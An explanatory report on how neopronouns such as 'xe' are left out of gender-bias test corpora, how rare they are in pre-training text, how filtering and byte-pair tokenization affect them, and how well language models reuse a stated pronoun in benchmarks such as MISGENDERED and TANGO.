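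A corpus can cover more genders without covering more pronouns. In *Beyond Binary Gender*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticise translation tests for assuming that everyone is male or female. They also argue that a neutral pronoun covers too many kinds of people to reveal bias against one of them, so they vary the noun instead. Their 3,116 pairs of English and Chinese sentences each have 14 versions, with phrases such as "the trans man" or "the lesbian" in place of "the person". On average, the four systems they tested translated the neutral, male and female versions better than any of the others. But the sentences still use only familiar pronouns, with *he* for the trans man and *they* in the neutral version. The test can therefore detect bias against people with a particular identity, but not whether a system fails to understand *xe*.

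### What labour statistics and Wikipedia can supply

Zhao and colleagues based the stereotypes in WinoBias on US labour statistics for 40 occupations. Women made up 2% of carpenters, 90% of nurses and 95% of secretaries. The dividing line is 50%, so *she* is the stereotypical pronoun for an editor (52% women) and *he* for a salesperson (48% women). Rudinger and colleagues used the same kind of figures for 60 occupations and explained that their gender categories "reflect limitations of the textual and real-world datasets we use".

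These employment statistics give the percentage of workers who are women and count everyone else as a man. They don't include pronouns, so nobody can look up how many paramedics go by *xe*. That matters because some findings depend on employment figures. Rudinger and colleagues, for example, concluded that software can exaggerate an existing imbalance. 38.5% of American managers were women, but only about 5% of mentions of *manager* in a large collection of web news were feminine, and none of the three systems they tested linked *she* to a manager.

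The lack of statistics is a good reason to leave *xe* out of that comparison, but not out of the corpus. Rudinger and colleagues had no employment figures for people called *they*, but still used the pronoun in a third of their sentences. This let them find that the rule-based system linked *they* to the occupation only 1% of the time, far less often than *he* or *she*.

GAP has a more serious problem, because its sentences come from existing text. Webster and colleagues' first automatic search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. To balance the corpus, they took a larger share of the feminine examples. Many of the feminine passages later proved unusable because both names belonged to the same woman, such as an actress and her character, so they also had to discard masculine examples. The final corpus has 4,454 passages, about 2,200 for each gender, with at most one passage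 per article for each pronoun form.

A neopronoun class of the same size would therefore need several hundred Wikipedia articles that use the pronoun for a person, in sentences that mention a second person it could be mistaken to refer to. Wikipedia is unlikely to have that many, given how seldom *xemself* appeared in the Reddit search. Balancing works for *she* because the examples exist and researchers only have to select more of them.

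GAP's search rules would also have excluded any neopronouns that did occur in the source text. The program looked for gendered pronouns near two names of the matching gender, so it first had to classify every pronoun and name as masculine or feminine. This rule also excluded singular *they*, although the word is common. A larger source of text would have solved the scarcity of neopronouns but not their exclusion by the search rules.

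### Verbs, and the people who write the sentences

Researchers who write their own sentences can type *xe* as easily as *she*, so scarcity is not a problem for them, but they do have to make the grammar work. About 20 of the 120 Winogender templates (17%) needed changes for singular *they*. *They* also creates ambiguity. When Gautam and colleagues wrote new templates, they found that if an advisor and a student discuss "their future", the phrase could mean the student's future or the future of both. The only two Winogender sentences that failed the human check both contained *they*.

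These difficulties help explain why some corpora include only *he* and *she*, but not why others add *they* and stop there. *Xe* takes the same verb forms as *he* and *she* and has no plural meaning. In GenderLexicon, the standard sentence ends in *by him*, *by her* or *by them*, so no verb depends on the pronoun, and Sabir and Sharma could have added *by xem* to all 837 sentences with a single replacement.

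A program that replaces *her* with a neopronoun has to choose between *xem* and *xyr*, because *her* is both an object and a possessive form. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem when they swapped masculine and feminine words in a training corpus, since *her* could become *him* or *his*. They solved it with software that identifies each word's grammatical role.

A further obstacle is finding writers who know neopronouns. For *ProText*, a team at Apple recruited 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write messages, emails and notes. The team told each writer how to refer to the main person, such as by a first name or as a firefighter, and which pronoun to use. None of the writers used neopronouns for themselves, and the team decided not to ask people to write with pronouns they did not know.

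This precaution was sensible because someone who has never used *fae* might write stilted sentences or mix up its forms, and a model's mistakes on such text would be hard to interpret. The team had already dropped combinations such as a *mom* called *he* because writers found them confusing and often produced inconsistent texts.

But the *ProText* team also showed the texts to eight LGBTQ people who often used neopronouns, and they confirmed that search and replace could produce neopronoun versions. The writers' inexperience therefore explains why nobody wrote original neopronoun texts, but not why the finished corpus has no neopronoun category.

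Eight people is a small group, and they judged only the texts that go into the model. The team proposes replacing *they* and *them*, but the program would also have to correct the verb, or "They seem fine" would become "Xe seem fine". The scoring rule would need a larger change because it accepts a neutral pronoun in any rewritten text. If the original used *xe* for someone and the model wrote *they*, this would not count as a mistake. The team acknowledges a similar problem for people who have asked for *he* or *she*, and suggests amending the rule for them. A neopronoun version would need the same amendment for every text.

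### Borrowed designs

Many new corpora reuse parts of old ones. WinoMT takes its sentences from the two 2018 tests. Other researchers have translated Winogender into new languages and adapted it to test logical inference. For GenderLexicon, Sabir and Sharma followed earlier work in using templates, gave ChatGPT an example sentence to imitate, and had three people correct the results. Reuse saves effort and lets researchers compare new results with old ones.

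Reusing a corpus can also drop a pronoun class. Sabir and Sharma tested their method on 178 Winogender sentences in 356 versions and reported results only for men and women, leaving out the *they* class that Rudinger and colleagues had included. Reuse does not have to narrow a test, however, since Gautam and colleagues kept most of Winogender's pairs of people and added *xe*.

*GKnow* tests whether a model keeps facts about gender separate from stereotypes. A model that continues "The woman is nice, isn't" with *she* is using the meaning of *woman*, but the same answer to "The nurse is nice, isn't" reflects a stereotype. The researchers say they kept to two genders because most related work did so and because the models they used "rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns". They acknowledge that this choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary people.

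Their data include scores for a neutral answer as well as the masculine and feminine ones, so the second reason can be checked. The neutral answer was *they* where the prompt called for a pronoun and *person* where it called for a gender. On the prompts about stereotypes, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave the neutral answer an average probability of 3.4% and never preferred it. Olmo-7B, another small model, gave it 9.7% and preferred it 6% of the time. So the second reason is accurate for these two models.

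But the neutral answer turned out to be informative. The researchers switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to its stereotyped predictions of gender, with this effect on the same prompts:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical gender | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% |

The model moved mainly towards the neutral answer, and the opposite-gender answer also became less likely. If the researchers had counted only the two gendered answers, the stereotypical share would have fallen from about 70% to 66%, and they would have missed most of the change. (The main warning in *GKnow* about this way of removing bias is that switching off these neurons also damaged the model's factual knowledge. On prompts such as the one about the woman, the probability of the correct answer fell from 91.5% to 79.9%.) An answer that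 a model rarely gives can be worth recording, because it may become common when the model changes.

Convenience also shapes research about LGBTQ people. Weber and colleagues examined 86 such papers from the main archive of language technology research, 25 of which dealt with pronouns. They found that methods were "often guided by the affordances of current models", meaning that researchers tend to study whatever existing models make easy to test, which is why templates are popular. Very few of the papers involved members of the communities they were about, who might have asked for other tests. The sample includes only papers that explicitly discuss queer people, so it comes from the part of the field most likely to consider neopronouns. Even so, most of the coreference work they found concentrated on gender-neutral language, and they name only two papers that also considered neopronouns.

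### A circular argument

The reasons that researchers give for leaving neopronouns out add up to a circle:

1. Neopronouns are rare in the text that models learn from.
2. Because they are rare, models handle them badly.
3. Because models handle them badly, researchers leave them out of tests.
4. Because the tests leave them out, nobody measures the failure, and developers have little reason to fix it.

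The claim about rarity is well supported for neopronouns, but it does not apply to *they*. In April 2025, *ProText* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash by asking each model to rewrite texts as journalism or to make them funnier. The models misgendered fewer than 5% of the people whom the original called *he* or *she*. When the original used *they* or no pronoun, the models often introduced *he* or *she*, usually in line with stereotypes. In one text about a Mrs. Thompson, GPT-4o changed *they* to *she* except inside a quotation. Gemini turned a single roofer called *they* into several "guys". *They* is a very common word, so models' difficulties with it must have other causes, such as its plural meaning and the influence of stereotypes.

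A pronoun's rarity also does not guarantee that a model will fail on it. Gautam and colleagues calculated how often a system interprets a sentence correctly with all four of *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*. Random guessing would achieve this 6.25% of the time. LingMess, the specialized system that scored so badly on *xe*, achieved it only 4.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for FLAN-T5-xl and 60.0% for SpanBERT-large, an older language model with extra training in coreference. *Xe* is rare in ordinary text, so the large differences between these systems probably come from how they were designed and trained. Gautam and colleagues suggest that FLAN-T5 benefited from practice in following instructions about coreference. On other tasks, models still tend to do worst on *xe*, so researchers can reasonably expect a model to struggle with it, but they cannot know that a particular model will fail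 until they test it.

The step from poor performance to exclusion is the weakest part of the circle. *ProText* justifies it by saying that "models currently struggle even with the more major categories", and expresses the hope that others will study neopronouns once models have improved. This reasoning has some merit, because a test cannot rank models that all score close to zero, and the effort might be better spent elsewhere. Checking new items also takes work. Winogender has 240 sentences per pronoun and ten human judgments on each sentence, so a fourth pronoun would have required 2,400 more judgments.

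However, poor performance is normally a reason to measure something. The team did include *they*, which the models struggled with, and got its most interesting results from it. Its evidence on neopronouns came from informal trials, and the models it tested have since been replaced by newer ones. Corpora last much longer than models. Researchers were still using Winogender in 2026, eight years after its release, so a category left out because one generation of models handled it badly may be missing from tests of many later generations.

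Specialized tests of neopronouns exist, but a developer who runs only a standard test will not see their results. For example, Meta's LLaMA team used Winogender, so it reported scores only for *he*, *she* and *they*. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* found that most newly developed models had not been evaluated for gender bias at all. Developers who skip the standard tests are unlikely to seek out a specialized one.

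Researchers could therefore add neopronouns to gender bias corpora without waiting for them to become common or for models to improve. With suitable templates, this takes little extra work. Gautam and colleagues used the same 360 templates for *xe* as for the other pronouns, which raised the number of test sentences from 1,080 to 1,440.

### When a narrow test is enough

For some questions, a small and tightly controlled set of pronouns is better. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies why a model picks a particular pronoun when a text mentions two people. In one example, the text calls a technician *they* and then a customer *she*, and the model has to fill in a pronoun for the technician. Each possible explanation predicts a different pronoun: the model will choose *they* if it connects the technician with the right pronoun,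 *she* if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and *he* if it follows the stereotype of technicians.

The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal state from one sentence to another to see whether the answer changed. The sentences had to match closely so that a change in the answer could have only one cause, and the researchers built three datasets of 14,400 items each to meet this requirement. By combining the three explanations, they could predict the models' choices with a similarity of 91% to 99.5%, depending on the model.

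Trinley and colleagues left out *xe* because neopronouns are rare in training data and models usually split them into several tokens. Three pronouns were enough to separate three explanations, so a fourth would have made the study harder without helping to answer its question. They say they cannot tell whether models process neopronouns in the same way. A follow-up study could perhaps start with the subject form *xe*, in models that keep it as a single token.

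Two pronoun classes were also enough for WinoBias to show that bias between *he* and *she* could be reduced. After finding the 26.6-point gap, Zhao and colleagues retrained the neural system on its original training text plus a copy with the genders swapped, and replaced its word data with a less biased version. The gap fell to 1.1 points, while F1 on ordinary text fell only from 67.7 to 66.3.

The debiasing method had the same limit as the test. It added a copy of the training data with men and women swapped, which gave the system no additional examples of singular *they* and none of *xe*. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their method "completely eliminates bias when evaluating on WinoBias", which is close to accurate because the claim is limited to that test. A developer who shortened this to "eliminates gender bias" would be extending the claim to people whom neither the test nor the added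 training data included.

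## How rare neopronouns are in text, and what that does to language models

Neopronouns are scarce both in the text that language models learn from and in the datasets that researchers use to test them. A model that sees few uses of *xe* in pre-training has little chance to learn how the word works, and researchers can't tell whether it has learned if their test data doesn't include the word. They can add *xe* to a test by writing new sentences or replacing the pronouns in old ones, but they can't write a whole pre-training corpus by hand.

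### Counts from web corpora

Hossain and colleagues counted pronouns in three pre-training corpora, adding together the five forms of each pronoun. In C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, they report 552.7 million documents for *he* and 2.5 million for *xe*, a ratio of about 220 to 1. The ratio is about 1,200 to 1 in the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, papers and code, and about 6,900 to 1 in OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit.

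Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *The SlayQA Benchmark of Social Reasoning*, counted each form separately in C4 and in Dolma, a larger open corpus. In Dolma, the subject form *he* has 965 million matches, about 450 times as many as *xe* (2.1 million) and 970 times as many as *thon* (0.99 million).

Bunzeck and Zarrieß describe their figures as word frequencies, while Hossain and colleagues describe theirs as numbers of documents. Yet the C4 figures from Bunzeck and Zarrieß for *he*, *him*, *himself* and *his* (counting *his* twice, since it fills two places in the set) add up to 552.7 million, exactly the figure that Hossain and colleagues give. The totals for *she* and *they* match too. Both teams evidently counted the same thing, so one of the two labels must be wrong. Either way, a page with both *he* and *his* adds to the total more than once, so 552.7 million is not a number of distinct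 pages. The totals for *xe* do not match. The separate forms add up to 1.4 million instead of 2.5 million, which would make the ratio about 380 to 1.

No comparable counts seem to exist for corpora from 2025 or 2026, partly because developers now publish less about their data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and found that most recent developers do not release the data or the programs that filtered it.

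### Most matches are not pronouns

All these ratios make neopronouns look more common than they are. In C4, *e* has 213.8 million matches, more than *he*, because *e* is also a letter. When Hossain and colleagues looked at the documents behind the counts, one of the top results for *co* was the page of a sign company in Colorado, whose postal abbreviation is CO. *Vi* is also a Roman numeral, *Xe* is the chemical symbol for xenon, and *thon* is French for "tuna".

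Comparing the forms within a set shows roughly how large the error is. In Dolma, *him* has half as many matches as *his*. If *xem* and *xyr* followed the same pattern, *xyr*'s 10,039 matches would imply about 5,000 for *xem*, but Dolma has 357,204. Many of the extra matches may be Vietnamese, in which *xem* is a common verb meaning "to watch" or "to look at".

In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) had found the same problem in the English Wikipedia, which contained over 15 million uses of *he*, 4,500 of *xe* and 7,400 of *ze*. Even these counts included few pronouns, because *Xe* was mostly the name of an organisation and *ze* was mostly a Polish word.

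They also trained GloVe on such text. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The nearest neighbours of *he* included *his*, *man* and *himself*. Those of *xe* were *xa*, *gtx*, *xf*, *tl* and *py*, and those of *ze* included *ya*, *zo* and *lvovic*. These results correctly reflect Wikipedia, where *xe* and *ze* are usually not pronouns.

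GloVe has only one vector for each spelling, so the company and the pronoun share a vector. Modern language models compute a new representation of a word in each sentence, so they can in principle distinguish the two if their training data includes enough examples of the pronoun.

### An estimate from reflexives

Reflexive forms are a better guide to how often people use a neopronoun, because there is hardly any other reason to write *xemself*. The Dolma figures from Bunzeck and Zarrieß change greatly when reflexives replace subject forms:

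| Set | Matches for subject form | Matches for reflexive |
|---|---|---|
| he | 965,297,366 | 134,674,595 |
| she | 544,245,250 | 63,594,961 |
| ze | 1,793,116 | 1,695 |
| xe | 2,134,212 | 626 |
| thon | 992,499 | 248 |
| co | 199,206,147 | 193 |
| ae | 4,135,288 | 161 |
| vi | 12,534,070 | 49 |

*Vi* has about six times as many subject matches as *xe*, but fewer than a tenth as many reflexives. (The table leaves out *e* and *ey*, which share the reflexive *emself*, with 2,341 matches.)

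The reflexives also allow a rough estimate of how many matches for *xe* are really the pronoun. In Dolma, *he* has 7.17 matches for each match for *himself*. If the same ratio holds for *xe* and *xemself*:

pronoun uses of *xe* ≈ 626 × 7.17 ≈ 4,500

That is about 0.2% of the 2.1 million matches. The estimate from the possessive is higher. *He* has 1.04 matches for each match for *his*. If *xe* and *xyr* occur in the same ratio, the 10,039 matches for *xyr* suggest about 10,400 uses of *xe*, or 0.5% of the 2.1 million.

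Both estimates are uncertain. Some people write *xirself* or *xyrself*, which a search for *xemself* misses. But many pages that list pronoun sets contain *xemself* without using it to refer to anyone, and in others, including some of the Reddit threads, people mock it. Even the higher estimate is in the thousands, not the millions. By these estimates, *he* would outnumber the pronoun by between 90,000 and 215,000 to 1, not 450 to 1.

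### A large test set with no neopronouns

Social IQa is a widely used test of reasoning about everyday social situations. Each of its 37,588 items has a short context, a question and three possible answers. In a typical item, someone sees Kai standing alone and goes over to talk to him, and the question is how Kai would feel.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß counted about 16,500 forms of *he*, 21,700 of *she* and 23,300 of *they* in Social IQa, but no neopronouns apart from a single *e*, which is probably a typo. The item writers do not seem to have avoided gender-neutral language, since *themself* appears 74 times and many characters have names like Alex that suit any gender.

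The absence is about what we would expect from the web counts. In Dolma, *himself* and *herself* together outnumber all the neopronoun reflexives that Bunzeck and Zarrieß counted by about 37,000 to 1. Social IQa has about 38,000 forms of *he* and *she*, so at that rate it would contain roughly one neopronoun. A test ten times larger would contain about ten, still too few to measure anything. Researchers who want neopronouns in a test have to add them deliberately, as Bunzeck and Zarrieß did when they rewrote part of Social IQa.

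### Do web filters cause the scarcity?

Before training a model, developers usually filter out web pages they consider toxic, sexual or badly written. This filtering can also remove harmless text by or about LGBTQ people, where neopronouns are most likely to appear.

The developers of C4 removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, religion or infant care. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive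 nor sexual.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran the same blocklist and three other filters on sentences from the web. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 66.9% of sentences that mentioned non-binary people and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that the blocklist removes three-quarters of all writing about transgender people. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%).

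Most of the flagged text was probably worth keeping. Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Two readers are too few to settle what counts as harmful, but their disagreement with the filters was large.

Dolma's developers used a classifier, a program that learns from examples to recognise toxic text. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, and it wrongly flagged 7.81% of them. None of these studies measured the effect on neopronouns themselves. The closest evidence is earlier research, cited in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024), which found that toxicity filters flagged Twitter users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles at very high rates.

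Even so, such filters cannot explain most of the scarcity. Neopronouns are rare mainly because people seldom write them. If a filter had removed three out of every four pages containing *xemself*, restoring them would raise the Dolma count from 626 to about 2,500, while *himself* has 135 million. Neopronouns are also no rarer in C4 than in Dolma, despite C4's crude blocklist. *Himself* outnumbers *xemself* by about 144,000 to 1 in C4 and 215,000 to 1 in Dolma, although the two corpora differ in many other ways.

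Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia, remove much more text. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, two quality filters removed 11% to 45% of mentions of named people, depending on the filter and the group, while the C4 blocklist removed at most 4.2%. A filter that selects for encyclopedic writing may remove many personal blogs and forum posts, but nobody has measured the effect on neopronouns.

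Filtering also affects which examples remain. Veloso and colleagues compared small models trained on different data. Those that predicted queer slang better tended to show slightly more bias against queer people, though the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that much of the text containing queer slang is hostile or written by outsiders. When they gave another small model extra training on their harmless sentences, it predicted the slang better and became less biased. For neopronouns too, a few thousand ordinary uses may help more than a larger number of jokes and arguments.

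### How byte-pair encoding splits a rare word

The rarity of neopronouns affects a model before it starts learning, because the tokenizer builds its vocabulary from word counts. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often around 50,000 tokens.

For example, suppose that a tiny text contains *him* 60 times, *them* 40 times, *his* 30 times and *xem* once. The first six merges are:

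| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + i | 90 | hi |
| 2 | hi + m | 60 | him |
| 3 | e + m | 41 | em |
| 4 | t + h | 40 | th |
| 5 | th + em | 40 | them |
| 6 | hi + s | 30 | his |

If the vocabulary is full at this point, *him*, *them* and *his* are single tokens. *Xem* stays split into *x* and *em* because that pair occurs only once. *Em* became a token because of *them*, not *xem*. The same happens in web-scale text, where *him* easily occurs often enough to become a single token, but *xem* and *xyr* do not.

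The method uses only frequency, so the fact that *xem* does the same job as *him* has no effect on the result. In the tokenizer that Ovalle and colleagues studied, forms of *he* and *she* take 1.20 tokens on average and forms of neopronouns take 1.87. The average for *he* and *she* is above 1 because *himself* becomes *him* and *self*. A model then has to learn that *x* followed by *em* is a pronoun, although both pieces also occur in many unrelated words.

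Filtering can have the same effect on an ordinary word. Dodge and colleagues found that a tokenizer built from the filtered C4 splits *sex* into *s* and *ex*, because the blocklist had removed the pages that contained it.

### Giving *xe* its own tokens

Ovalle and colleagues tested whether this splitting contributes to misgendering. They used four models from Pythia, an open model family trained on the Pile. The models have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so they are tiny by current standards.

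Each test item stated a person's pronouns and left a gap for one. The main score, consistency, is how often the model chose the stated set. The researchers also measured two grammatical errors. A case error is choosing the wrong form within a set, as in "Hers went to the store". An injection error is preferring a sentence with an ungrammatical extra word before the pronoun, such as "the fan asked these xem for an autograph". The ranges below cover all four models:

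| Measure | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 73–97% | 56–76% | 0–0.7% |
| Case errors | 3–8% | 3–24% | 76–80% |
| Injection errors | 4–24% | 3–17% | 85–95% |

The models almost never chose *xe* for someone who used it, and they usually chose wording that put a word like *the* or *these* before it, as if it were a noun. Consistency correlated with the two kinds of grammatical error at −0.45 to −0.63, so more grammatical errors went with more misgendering. But these correlations cannot separate the effect of splitting a word into pieces from the effect of its rarity, because a rare word is split and also has few examples.

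To separate them, the researchers added whole tokens for *xe*, *xem*, *xir* and *xirs* to the vocabulary, a method they call pronoun tokenization parity. The new tokens started with random vectors, so the models needed further training to learn them. For the training text, the researchers replaced between 10% and 50% of the *he* and *she* pronouns in 462,345 Wikipedia biographies with forms of *xe*. They trained some models with the new tokens and others with the original split ones, updating either the whole model or only the token vectors.

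These are the results for the smallest model when 10% of the pronouns were *xe*:

| Further training | Consistency for he | Consistency for she | Consistency for xe | Injection errors for xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% | 85.0% |
| Whole model, split tokens | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% | 89.5% |
| Whole model, new tokens | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Vectors only, split tokens | 86.5% | 72.9% | 16.8% | 65.4% |
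| Vectors only, new tokens | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 34.8% |

The new tokens more than doubled consistency for *xe* with the same biographies. The highest score was 58.4%, when half the pronouns were *xe* and only the vectors were adjusted. Training the whole model on the same text with split tokens gave 14.1%. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, since a model can choose a whole token in one step. But injection errors, which are measured by comparing sentences that contain the same pronoun, also fell sharply.

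Extra examples did much less. When the researchers trained the whole model with split tokens, raising the share of *xe* from 10% to 50% left consistency between 10% and 14.5%, with no upward trend. With the new tokens, consistency fell from 37.8% to 26.7% over the same range. Examples still matter, because the first ones, up to the 10% share, raised consistency from 0.7% to 14.5%, and even that share is thousands of times higher than on the web. But a developer who adds more text without changing the tokenizer may gain little.

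The fix also has limits. Case errors for *xe* remained at 57% or more in the table's four trained versions, so the models still often confused *xem* with *xir*. The version that scored highest on *xe* in the table lost almost 12 points on *he*. A developer also has to add tokens separately for each pronoun set, which is feasible for *xe* but not for the 2,259 sets that people typed into the 2025 Gender Census.

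### Is scarcity the whole explanation?

Hossain and colleagues found no tendency for models to do better on neopronouns with higher raw counts. *Co* had far more matches than *thon*, but models got *co* right 2.1% of the time and *thon* 18.1%. Reflexive counts explain the low scores better. *Co*, *ae* and *vi* have the fewest reflexives in Dolma and the three lowest scores. But these counts do not explain why *thon* scored highest, ahead of *xe* and *ze*, which have more reflexives. The comparison is rough because the models learned from various corpora, not from Dolma.

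Splitting, too, is only part of the explanation. The tokenizers that Bunzeck and Zarrieß examined keep *co* whole, but that helps little if the token nearly always means "company" or "Colorado". Splitting seems to do most harm to words that are also rare. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, splits *herself* into three pieces, as many as *xemself*, but *herself* is common enough for a model to learn it anyway.

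Later models handle neopronouns better, although *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) still describes the words as rare in common datasets. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3, Claude 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro used neopronouns correctly more often than smaller models did, and left them out less often. These four models still sometimes replaced a neopronoun with a more familiar pronoun, and they were much less accurate with neopronouns than with *he* and *she*. The paper attributes the remaining gap partly to how often pronouns appear in training data and partly to alignment, the later stage of training when developers adjust how a model behaves.

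The improvement has several possible reasons. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a word. Training to follow instructions may also help, as Gautam and colleagues suggested for FLAN-T5. When a prompt lists all five forms of *xe*, a model can copy the right one without having already learned the set. Developers may also have added text with neopronouns to their training data, but they have not published the data needed to check this.

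## Whether models use a stated neopronoun correctly

Pronoun fidelity means reusing the pronoun that a text has given for a person. If a user tells a chatbot that Sam goes by *xe*, the chatbot should keep calling Sam *xe*. Since 2023, models have become far better at this when the text is about one person and lists the pronoun's forms. They are much less reliable when the text also mentions someone with a different pronoun, although the main tests of this cover only models that anyone can download.

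### Reusing, guessing and resolving a pronoun

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, named the task and defined it formally. Their test items resemble this invented one:

- Introduction: The baker was tired because xe had slept badly.
- Distractor: The customer was cheerful because she had just eaten.
- Task sentence: The baker said that ___ had burned the first loaves.

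The introduction links a person to a pronoun. A distractor is a sentence about another person with another pronoun, and an item may have several distractors or none. The task sentence returns to the baker, so the only correct answer is *xe*. A model with perfect fidelity would always make this probability as high as possible:

P(gap = *xe* | introduction, distractors)

The vertical bar means "given".

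If the task sentence stands alone, any pronoun would be grammatical, so the model's choice reflects the pronouns it tends to produce. When Gautam and colleagues removed the other sentences, the models favoured *he*. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* describes a similar test with openings such as "My friend is a doctor", in which none of 22 models ever continued with a neopronoun. Neither result is a failure of fidelity, because the prompts did not state a pronoun.

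Resolving a pronoun means identifying the person it refers to, while reusing one means choosing the right pronoun for a known person. After reading "The baker apologised to the customer because xe had burned the bread", a model could correctly link *xe* to the baker and still write *he* in its next sentence.

### MISGENDERED, the first large test

For MISGENDERED, Hossain and colleagues wrote ten sentences with a gap for each of the five pronoun forms. They combined these with 500 first names and 11 pronoun sets, namely *he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns. They also varied how the text stated a person's pronouns, either in a separate sentence or in brackets after the name, and which of the five forms it listed. Multiplying these choices gives the size of the test:

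50 sentences × 500 names × 11 pronoun sets × 2 styles × 7 selections of forms = 3.85 million items

The researchers tested 19 models with up to about 7 billion parameters, none of them a chatbot. They took a model's answer to each item to be the most probable of the 11 pronouns in the required form. Average accuracy was 75.9% for *he* and *she*, 34.2% for *they* and 7.7% for neopronouns, including 14.1% for *xe* and 1.0% for *vi*.

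Picking at random from 11 options would be right about 9% of the time, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns. This means they consistently favoured other pronouns, even though the right one was in the text.

Listing more forms raised accuracy on neopronouns a little, from 4.8% when the text gave only the subject and object forms to 9.4% when it gave all five. When the text gives only *xe/xem*, a model has to infer *xyr* or have learned it already. But missing forms cannot explain most of the failures, because every statement included the subject form and the models still chose it correctly only 3.2% of the time.

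The models also often failed to use a stated *he* or *she* when the person's name was typical of another gender. For people whose stated pronoun was *he*, accuracy was 92.1% with typically male names and 34.7% with typically female ones. For *she*, it was 44.2% with typically male names and 91.4% with typically female ones.

Hossain and colleagues then put solved examples before the question. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%. Two other models improved with up to six examples and got worse with more. The examples also lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy on *they* from 92.5% to 80.7%.

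### TANGO and free text

*I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) tested which pronouns models use in their own sentences. Its dataset, TANGO, has 2,880 openings for a model to continue, 480 each for *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey* and *fae*. They were adapted from sentences in the Nonbinary Wiki, a volunteer-written website. One introduces Casey, an actor, and adds that "they are known for their roles in film". Unlike MISGENDERED, the openings show the pronoun in use instead of listing its forms.

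The researchers first tried to find the relevant pronouns in the output with coreference software, but the software failed on neopronouns, so they instead checked only the first pronoun in each continuation. On 1,200 continuations, this method agreed with the majority verdict of paid readers 85% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

The readers also made mistakes, misjudging 45% of the neopronoun examples in a trial and 17% after a short lesson. The table shows how often each model kept to the given pronoun. The figures for the three older models come from the readers' judgments.

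| Model | he and she | they | xe, ey and fae |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 84% | 37% | 17% |
| OPT (350 million) | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 96% | 95% | 74% |

OPT's 61% is misleading because the model often repeated the opening instead of continuing it, which automatically produced the right pronoun. Readers rated its text the least coherent of the three. A chatbot that restates the opening before continuing would score higher for the same reason.

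ChatGPT's result is more informative because, with neopronouns, it almost never made a grammatical error that the older models made. When those models used *fae*, which is also a word for fairies, as a subject, they put *the* or *a* in front of it 43% of the time, much like the Pythia models with *xe*. By early 2023, then, a leading chatbot could use a neopronoun in its own sentences most of the time, while the smaller models in MISGENDERED rarely chose one from a list.

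The older models also kept *they* more often for a socially distant person, such as "the cellist in my orchestra", than for someone referred to by name. English speakers show the same pattern, reading *they* more easily when it refers to a stranger. This is unhelpful for people who have chosen *they* as their pronoun, since others usually refer to them by name.

### MISGENDERED+ and the chatbots of 2025

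*Do They Understand Them?* returned to the fill-in task in 2025 with an updated benchmark, MISGENDERED+, and five newer models. The table shows accuracy on *he*, *they* and the average of the eight neopronouns, first without solved examples and then with them:

| Model | he | they | Neopronouns | he, with examples | they, with examples | Neopronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
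| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 86.4% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 98.4% | 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 71.6% |
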